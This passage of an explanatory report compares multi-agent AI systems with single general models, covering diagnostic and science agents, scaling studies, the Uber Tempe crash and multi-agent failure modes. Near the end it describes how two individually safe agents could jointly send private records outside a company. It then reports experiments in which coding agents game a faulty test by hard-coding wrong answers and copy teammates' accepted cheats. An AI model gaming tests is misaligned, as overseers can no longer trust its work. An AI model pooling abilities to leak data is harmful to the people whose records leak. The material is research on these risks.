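Neither study followed patients or measured the quality of their treatment, and a correct diagnosis helps only if it comes in time and leads to better care. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO with physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will receive normal care and also talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) says the company gave no start date. Google has already tested its own diagnostic system, AMIE, with patients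 at the same hospital. According to 字母榜, 98 people completed a conversation with AMIE and then an appointment, and a physician supervised each conversation live.

### Research teams made of copies

A judge can check a diagnosis against a known answer, but in scientific research nobody knows the answer beforehand, so researchers have to test ideas by experiment. In three systems from 2025, copies of general models proposed ideas that people then tested in a laboratory. The models these systems used are now well behind the best.

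*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o played a principal investigator, several scientists and a critic. The researchers wanted to adapt existing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments that can attach to a virus, to newer variants of the Covid-19 virus. The GPT-4o agents discussed the project in meetings, and a human researcher set the agenda.

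The copies of the general model planned the work and used three narrow tools to make predictions about proteins. They decided to modify four known nanobodies and wrote software to connect the tools. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, suggested changes. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each altered nanobody would fit against the virus, and Rosetta, a program based largely on physics, estimated how tightly it would bind.

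The system produced 92 nanobody designs, and human scientists tested them in the laboratory. As intended, two bound better to one of the newer variants, JN.1 or KP.3, while still binding strongly to the original virus. But binding alone doesn't show that a nanobody would protect a person from infection. No human team worked on the same problem for comparison.

Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025), mainly generates and ranks hypotheses. Copies of Gemini 2.0 propose, review and combine ideas, and debate them in a tournament. The system relies more on published research than on specialist models. In one project, it suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose some for testing, and several slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory.

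In another project, researchers at Imperial College London asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Their experiments had shown that the DNA takes tails from different viruses that infect bacteria, but they had not yet published this finding. The co-scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. Those two days are not directly comparable to the team's years of work, because the team had already published a large clue in the title of their 2023 paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. The co-scientist still had to work out that tails from different viruses would let the DNA reach different bacteria, but it did none of the experiments that established the answer.

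Google also reported that the co-scientist's ideas surpassed those of human experts working without it, but the ratings came from the system's own tournament. *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan et al., 2025) reports a more informative test, a small laboratory comparison between the system and a scientist. The co-scientist suggested three types of drug target for liver scarring, and Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, chose two others. In tests on lab-grown liver tissue, drugs aimed at two of the system's three targets reduced scarring, while drugs aimed at Peltz's two did not. Five targets and one scientist are far too few to establish whether the co-scientist or a human expert is better at choosing targets.

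Robin, built by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also uses the results of experiments to plan the next ones. *Robin: A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb et al., 2025) describes how the system looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Some of its agents search the literature and another analyses data. The agents proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People carried out the experiments and gave Robin the data.

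One drug in the first batch, which blocks enzymes called ROCK, worked. Robin then proposed a related drug, ripasudil, which worked better. Doctors in Japan already use ripasudil to treat glaucoma, another eye disease. The experiments confirmed its effect on cells in a dish but did not show that it improves patients' sight.

FutureHouse did not have eye researchers search for a treatment under the same conditions. Those researchers would have had earlier work to build on, since Zandi and colleagues linked ROCK to macular degeneration in 2015, though through its effect on immune cells.

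## Is a composed system better than one strong general model?

A team of copies of one general model usually does no better than that model working alone with the same amount of computation. The main exception is work that agents can divide up and do at the same time. Researchers have rarely run controlled tests of this kind on separately trained specialists, so the case for and against them rests mostly on contest results, costs and general arguments.

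### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team on six sets of tasks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight on two of the task sets), for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and architecture. Every architecture had the same prompts and tools and the same limit on total reasoning tokens, so the agents in a team had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

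In the independent team, the agents had no contact, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised team, an orchestrator handed out the work and checked the results. The agents in the decentralised team debated, and the hybrid team had an orchestrator and let the workers message one another. The table gives average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams.

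| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding facts on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |

On financial analysis, the orchestrator scored 28 percentage points higher than the single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. In Minecraft, the independent team scored 40 points lower than the single agent, a relative loss of 70%. The average effect over all tasks and teams was almost exactly zero.

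The agents' records suggest why the results on these two tasks differed. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, though the first two jobs took no effort and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages about a three-step task. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and ran out of budget before it had examined any of them in depth.

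### Does the benefit stop at 45%?

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation to predict a system's score from the model's ability, the task and several measures of coordination. In this equation, the benefit of adding agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises, and it reaches zero at about 45%. Above that level, the losses from coordination outweigh the gains from extra agents. When the researchers checked this rule on software repair and command-line work, it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%).

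The 45% threshold is less exact than it looks. It is the ratio of two coefficients (0.040 ÷ 0.236), and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even its sign is uncertain. The shrinking benefit was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for having only six task sets. The finding that scores are higher on tasks where a single agent already does well remained clear, but it is much less surprising. The office tasks are an exception to the threshold, since a single agent completed 63% of them and debate still raised this to 66%. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version, describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

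The full equation predicts scores only weakly. It explained about 37% of the variation among results held out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A far simpler equation, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the measurements of messages, overhead and errors improved the predictions very little. The full equation was better at ranking, and picked the best architecture for 87% of the held-out configurations. But those configurations came from the same six task sets, and predicting scores on an entirely new kind of task proved much harder.

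Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. The number of failed tasks rose far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams, for example, failed 63% of the time on average and single agents 53%. Central checking greatly reduced some kinds of mistake. For example, agents in independent teams left out a fact they had already established in 24% of cases, compared with 8% under an orchestrator.

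The strongest models in this experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. If the threshold is roughly right, newer models will have passed it on many of these tasks, so teams would now help on fewer of them. Teams would instead help on harder tasks, which a single agent still mostly fails.

### What a message can and cannot add

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect that a single agent will do at least as well as a team. The argument has four steps:

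1. A single agent has the whole question and all its earlier reasoning available. Call this material C.
2. In a team, the next agent works from a message, M, that the first agent wrote using C.
3. Writing a message can lose information about the right answer, but can't create any. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality and write it as I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where Y is the right answer and I measures how much one thing reveals about another.
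4. Whatever the next agent could do with M, the first agent could do as well, by writing M for itself and carrying on from there. The best possible single agent therefore makes no more errors than the best possible team.

They tested this with four models on questions that require several facts in sequence. Each system had a fixed limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The table shows average accuracy for a single agent, a team that split the question into steps, and a debate.

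| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Team working in steps | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the first row because 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent leads on average, but its lead over debate is never more than three points and almost disappears at the higher limits. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model they tested, debate beat the single agent by three to five points on the harder set of questions. Much of that gap closed when they told the single agent to consider different readings of the question before answering. The single agent had been stopping well short of its token limit, so part of debate's advantage came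 from making the model think for longer.

#### When one model can't use everything it has

The four steps describe an ideal reader that makes full use of C, but real models overlook facts in the middle of long texts and lose track of what matters. To imitate this, Tran and Kiela corrupted the material given to Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better. At 70%, the team working in steps was clearly better, probably because going through the material in stages helped filter out the random tokens.

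Neither adding irrelevant sentences nor deleting tokens reversed the order. The experiment therefore gives some support for using a team when misleading material overwhelms a single model, but it doesn't establish how long a text has to be before a team is worthwhile. The questions were also all text only, and none of the systems had tools.

#### When the agents hold different evidence

The argument also assumes that the first agent started with all the evidence. Suppose three agents each hold one random digit, 0 or 1, and the right answer depends on whether the three digits add up to an odd number. Any one or two of the agents can only guess, but all three can work out the answer if they share their digits. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, uses this case to show that communication can add information only when the agents' private evidence, taken together, reveals something that their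 shared evidence does not.

But agents that hold all the evidence between them also have to share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on a choice among four candidates. All five copies saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six private facts that favoured the right one. A single copy with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five copies chose correctly 18% of the time when they debated with their partial evidence, compared with 8% when they voted without discussion and 25% for picking at random. In 94% of cases, at least one agent left out a private fact, and most agents settled on the wrong candidate at the start.

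A stronger model might share its evidence better, but the result still counts against dividing evidence that one model could have read in full. A team makes more sense when nobody can put the evidence in one place, for instance because it is too long or because different organisations hold it and may not release it.

### Why the studies disagree

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (May 2026). They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 exam questions and compared several ways of using up to 20 times the computation needed for a single answer.

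| Method | How it works | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The model reasons once and answers | 64.3% |
| Voting | The model answers several times and the most common answer wins | 68.7% |
| Debate | Copies answer, read one another's answers and revise | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | Copies write drafts, further copies combine all the drafts into better ones, and a last copy writes the answer | 71.4% |

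(Mixture-of-agents is unrelated to mixture-of-experts, which divides up the inside of a single model.)

Debate beat voting by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7, but each accuracy figure is uncertain by about three points either way. Wunderlich and colleagues reply that the same pattern recurs across similar settings and on a second benchmark. But they chose each method's best setting using the same questions they used to compare the methods, and the two team methods have more settings to vary, so a method can win by luck. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, choosing the best of 20 team designs that were no better than the baseline gave a false win 25% of the time, compared with 2% when selection and testing were kept separate.

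Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies, including the three above, and argues that much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares a team with. Five agents debating for three rounds call the model 15 times. If researchers compare the result with a single answer, they can't tell whether the discussion helped or whether 15 calls of any kind would have helped as much.

In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, for example, debate among five copies of a model made their answers worse and took extra computation. A simple vote on the answers the copies gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% after the debate. Debate seems to help only when it is compared with a single answer, which was right 67.0% of the time on average.

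Across the whole audit, teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage vanished when the single model could also answer several times and vote. Compared with a single model that used voting or had a matched computing budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. They averaged lower scores in eight of the nine studies. In the ninth, by Wunderlich and colleagues, teams averaged two points higher, but the audit counts this result as undetermined because the study compared methods at roughly similar computing times without matching the computation for each question.

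The audit's average also needs some caution, because six of the nine studies were sceptical tests of claims about teams, and one study supplied over a third of the data. Where researchers had actually matched a budget, teams were only 1.2 points behind. The range of results predicted for a new study, based on the audit, includes a benefit. There is therefore good evidence that discussion among copies adds little on exam-style questions, but much weaker evidence that it does harm.

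These results don't count against repeating work and voting on it, as MAKER does to solve the Towers of Hanoi. The studies treat voting without discussion as a single-model method, and it is the one that teams have the most trouble beating. One reason may be that discussion destroys the independence that makes voting work. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran debates among copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the copies all agreed on a wrong answer for 16% of the questions, compared with 2% for five copies that never communicated.

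### Paying for more than one agent can use

Comparing systems at equal compute is the right way to test whether a design is efficient. But a customer may care more about getting the best answer, and a team of agents can sometimes make good use of computation that a single agent can't. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which Claude Opus 4 divided a question among several copies of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, which searched at the same time. On the company's internal test, the team scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone in relative terms, so if Opus had scored 40%, for example, the team would have scored 76%. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team found them by splitting up the list, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

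The team also used far more computation. Anthropic says that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. Its engineers attribute the gain mainly to the extra tokens. The team's result is consistent with the one on financial analysis, where the work also split into separate searches, but it doesn't show that the team would have outperformed a single agent given the same number of tokens. In its 2026 advice to developers, Anthropic says a team uses three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for the same task, and recommends teams only where they overcome a specific limit. It reports that some developers had built separate agents for planning, doing and reviewing, and found that the agents used more tokens on coordinating than on the work.

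Programming is harder to divide than searching, because the pieces have to fit together afterwards. *CooperBench* (2026) tests pairs of agents by having each agent add one feature to the same program. In January, the paper reported a "curse of coordination", with pairs doing much worse than one agent that added both features. By May, the benchmark's website (CooperBench, 2026) showed more mixed results from about 650 tasks. One agent succeeded 56% of the time, a pair that shared only the code 51%, and a pair with a leader, a shared task list and a common notepad 61%. Organisation can therefore make a pair modestly more successful than one agent, though the pair takes slightly longer.

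### What happened to the specialists in mathematics

Nearly all of these experiments used general models in different roles. Kim and colleagues tried some teams that mixed stronger and weaker models, mostly without benefit, but left the question of teams of models trained for different fields for future work. The information argument doesn't settle that question either. A message can't contain more information than its writer had, but a protein model can give a language model information from its training that appears nowhere else in their conversation.

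The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a rough comparison, because specialized systems and general models have attempted it in successive years. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned a silver-medal score of 28 points out of 42, but needed days of computing and people to translate the problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score of 35 points with a general language model. These models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours per session. A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

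General models therefore overtook a purpose-built system within a year, in a field that seemed well suited to specialized systems. But the problems, the computing and the state of the art all changed from one year to the next, so this was not a controlled test. The result also doesn't clearly show that one model is better than several, because Google DeepMind's 2025 entry explored many lines of reasoning in parallel and combined them before answering, much as a composed system might. And when an "AI system" gets a perfect score, we can't tell from the score how many models contributed to it.

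Mathematics may also favour general models more than most fields, because people write it down in text and a model can practise on problems with known answers. Nobody has replaced AlphaFold or the drone-racing systems with a general chatbot. These specialists learned from protein structures and simulated flight, which ordinary text describes poorly. A drone also has to react within milliseconds. In such fields a general model can still plan the work and call the specialist, as the GPT-4o scientist agents did when they designed nanobodies.

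### The bitter lesson and the case for specialists

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for general methods in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton observed that over 70 years of AI, researchers repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but the programs then stopped improving, and simpler methods that could use more computation overtook them. In chess, massive search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical learning beat programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton expected search and learning to keep winning because they scale with computation, which keeps getting cheaper.

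Sutton's "bitter lesson", that search and learning eventually beat hand-built knowledge as computing power grows, is a problem for any composed system whose divisions come from people. An engineer who passes text between a speech recogniser and a translator has decided that only the words matter, and the system can't learn otherwise. The merging of modules in drone racing and at Waymo fits Sutton's pattern. But his argument is about hand-built knowledge, and narrow models can also do without such knowledge. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, was narrow and learned almost entirely by playing against itself. Making many attempts and checking them is also a form of search. The lesson counts against fixed divisions of labour more than against having several components, and a developer could follow it by training an orchestrator to find its own division.

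Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue for specialists in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is best for every possible problem. They also argue that, because resources are limited, a system that uses all its capacity for a few tasks should beat one that spreads the same capacity over many. They add that evolution and markets also tend to reward specialists.

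Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected to the underlying claim that human intelligence is specialised. They said that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On this view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

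The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because it averages over every possible problem, including ones with no pattern at all, while the problems people care about share a lot of structure. Learning to program may help a model reason about law, so covering more tasks may take fewer extra resources than the argument assumes and may even improve performance. The resource argument also compares systems of equal size. In practice, the developer of a general model can spread its cost over hundreds of millions of users and spend far more than anyone would on a model for one profession. Even if only a small share of that larger model is useful to the profession, it can be more useful than the whole of a small specialized model.

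Goldfeder and colleagues propose judging AI by how quickly it can learn a new task to a superhuman level. They expect it to start from broad knowledge of the world, and don't want developers to build every specialist from scratch. A general model trained further for particular jobs would be close to what they describe, and could supply the components of a composed system.

### Where small models save money

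A general model that can do every step of a job may still be wasteful for the easy ones. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at Nvidia argue this in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). Much of what an agent uses its language model for is narrow and repetitive, such as choosing a tool or filling in a form. The researchers estimate that running a model with seven billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. They recommend recording an agent's calls to its model, grouping similar ones, and training a small model for each group, while a large model handles the rest.

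"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that small models could take over between 40% and 70% of the calls in three existing agent systems. If a small model costs a twentieth as much per call, moving 60% of the calls to it would cut the bill by 57%. The lower price could also outweigh the cost of coordination. A team of small models that uses five times as many tokens as a single agent, at a twentieth of the price, costs a quarter as much. But the shares are the researchers' own judgement, and they did not rebuild the systems to check whether the quality would hold up.

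Other evidence suggests that this depends on which steps a developer gives to small models. ToolOrchestra's small orchestrator still passed the hard parts to larger models. Wunderlich and colleagues tried dozens of ways of combining copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and all of them answered fewer than 53% of the exam questions correctly, while one answer from the 70B model got 64%. In their best mixture-of-agents system, accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 69.6% when a small model wrote the final answer from the large models' drafts, but it fell to 52.9% when small models wrote the drafts and the large one wrote the final answer. The final answer takes only one of the system's 16 calls, so using a small model there saves very little.

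## Why can a system fail when each of its parts works?

A component can do what its designers specified and still give the next component something it can't use, or leave out something it needs. Testing each part on its own may not reveal the problem. A well-documented example is the fatal crash of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own driving system and was testing it at night with a human operator in the driver's seat. The car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the driving system had recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip.

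The system detected objects with radar, lidar and cameras, and classified each one as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted each object's path from its class and earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system restarted its prediction without using the earlier positions.

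| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
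| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, but whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her movement. The classifier also failed, because it never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The misclassification did not have to be fatal. The radar detected the woman about 350 feet ahead, and the car needed roughly 135 feet to stop under the system's braking limits. A continuous record of her positions would have shown her crossing the road, however the classifier labeled her.

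With 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to steer to the right of her, which could work only if she stayed still. Three tenths of a second later, that route was blocked, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the system allowed. This triggered a rule called action suppression, which withheld braking for one second while the system rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently.

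The system did not warn the operator when the delay began. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for full braking to prevent the crash. In that situation, the system was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

#### Two backups that did not help

Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

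The operator was the remaining backup. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected the woman, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

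Uber later changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. It also left Volvo's braking switched on. In a simulation of the crash, Uber's newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. The simulation included several changes at once, so it doesn't show which would have been enough.

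Cicero broke promises for a similar reason. Its planner could change a move after its dialogue model had promised it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites earlier research showing that interactions between components can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. It argues that checking the components therefore can't replace checking the whole system.

### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

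*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies the causes of failure in seven systems in which language-model agents work together. Human experts developed a list of 14 failure types from records of the agents' work, and a language model then used the list to label 1,642 records.

| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier conversation (2.8%), departing from an assigned role (1.5%) |
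| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against their own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for missing information (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
| Checking | 24% | Approving wrong work (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

"Misalignment" here means that agents work at cross purposes. It has nothing to do with whether a model shares human values.

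About 29% of the failures were repeated steps or actions that contradicted an agent's own reasoning, and an agent working alone can make both mistakes. The share of each type of failure therefore doesn't measure how much of the failure came from dividing the work among agents. Design clearly mattered, because one system's success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points with better prompts and by 15.6 with a new structure, using the same model.

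The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now far behind the best. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) looked for the same failure types in newer models and found that approving wrong work was the type that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this link is unavoidable, because when a run ends with a wrong answer, any check it included has usually failed to catch the error.

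According to *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, failed runs often finish without any error signal. This makes it hard to tell which component failed. Later components may also build on the wrong result. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors grew most in teams whose agents worked independently.

### Components that don't fit together

A model can be good at a single step and still fail when the step is part of a sequence. *EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on writing code for transactions on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Of the tasks, 62 required one action, such as a transfer, and the other 45 required the model to plan and carry out several in order, such as approving the use of a token and then exchanging it. After each step, software ran the model's code and returned the result.

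Two models specialised in programming scored much lower on the longer tasks than on single actions. Devstral fell from 47% of the available points to 0.5%, and Qwen3-Coder fell from 29% to 4%. DeepSeek V3.2, a general model, scored about the same as Devstral on single actions, with 50%, but earned 81% on the longer tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute the specialists' lower scores on the longer tasks to repeated format errors, such as leaving out a line that loads a required software library.

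These errors occurred between one model and the program that ran its code, so they don't show how well specialist models work together. One of the specialists, the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B, scored only 2% on single actions.

*MASLab* (2025) reports failures in AgentVerse, a system in which a language model first recruits a set number of agents by listing them in a fixed format. With Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, format errors caused 22% to 57% of the system's failures, depending on the questions. Stronger models probably make fewer of these errors, but a system that stops at the recruiting step can't use the abilities of the agents it would have recruited.

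#### When the strongest models did worst

In the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), the researcher Rui Yang Teo describes a system of agents that investigates errors in supplier invoices. Teo and a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices. The combination with the strongest reasoning model and a premium document reader resolved 91% of the invoices without human help. A budget combination resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all 44.

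The most capable combination therefore came last, but it was only four invoices behind the best, a gap that could be due to chance. All the failures occurred when the system had to apply five competing rules to decide whether two invoices were duplicates. Teo attributes them to the strongest model being less likely than a simpler one to flag borderline matches. If so, the failures occurred because the model was poorly suited to that task, not because of the handoffs.

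Teo did find a handoff problem in another combination, which paired the strongest reasoning model with a cheaper document reader to save money. The pair used about 68% more computation per invoice because the reasoning model had to clean up messy text before it could start on the invoice. Testing either model alone would not have revealed this extra computation.

Adding a supervisor that could send work back slowed the system without resolving any more invoices. The test invoices had clearly defined errors, though, and Teo expects another attempt might help more with ambiguous ones.

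### Does safety carry over from the parts to the whole?

Suppose a company forbids sending customers' private records outside the company. One of its agents can read the records but can't send anything outside, and another can send email outside but can't read the records. Neither agent can break the rule alone, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument. Here u₁ is the ability to read the records, u₂ is the ability to send email outside, and f is the forbidden result. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible. The closure of a set of abilities, written cl, is everything an agent with those abilities can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure does not contain f.

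- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

Two safe sets can therefore combine into an unsafe one. This requires a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one condition, a single agent could already reach anything that the agents could reach together. Testing agents in pairs isn't enough either, because a rule can have three conditions, each met by a different agent. For the same reason, a person may be able to cause harm deliberately by combining models that are each safe alone.

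The proof is short, and Spera acknowledges that logicians and security engineers have known about the effect for decades. It shows that a system built from safe parts can be unsafe, but not how often this happens. Spera also reports that 42.6% of the recorded agent tasks in two public collections included a step that needed several abilities at once. That figure counts ordinary steps as well as dangerous ones, so it is weak evidence of the size of the risk.

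If engineers know all the rules, software can quickly check a whole system by computing the closure of its agents' combined abilities. Knowing the rules is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of what a general model's abilities make possible in combination. The proof also assumes that agents pool everything they can do. The company in the example could keep both agents and stay safe by blocking private records at the handoff, but it would have to check the handoff as well as each agent.

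#### Six risks inside one organisation

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, reached the same conclusion in a guide for organisations that use AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six kinds of failure:

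- One agent's errors spread through the others and grow.
- Agents misread messages, lose information or get stuck in conversational loops.
- Agents built on similar models all fail on the same input, which the guide calls monoculture collapse.
- Agents agree with one another's mistakes instead of checking them independently.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or is trying to do.
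- Each agent pursues its own objective sensibly, but the combined result is bad for the organisation.

Monoculture collapse has strong support, because even different companies' models often choose the same wrong answer. The guide draws on existing research and doesn't estimate how common each failure is. It also assumes that one organisation controls every agent, and focuses more on unreliable agents than deceptive ones. The institute has since extended its analysis to agents from different organisations in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

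### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy one another's rule-breaking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. The expected answer in one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. Agents were told not to write code to get round particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

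When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of members' code. Software labelled code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing a cheat explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also said that code passing the tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, with no teammates' code to copy, 30 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, where every agent read the sentence, adding one accepted cheat to an otherwise honest record raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

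These figures are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments. One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

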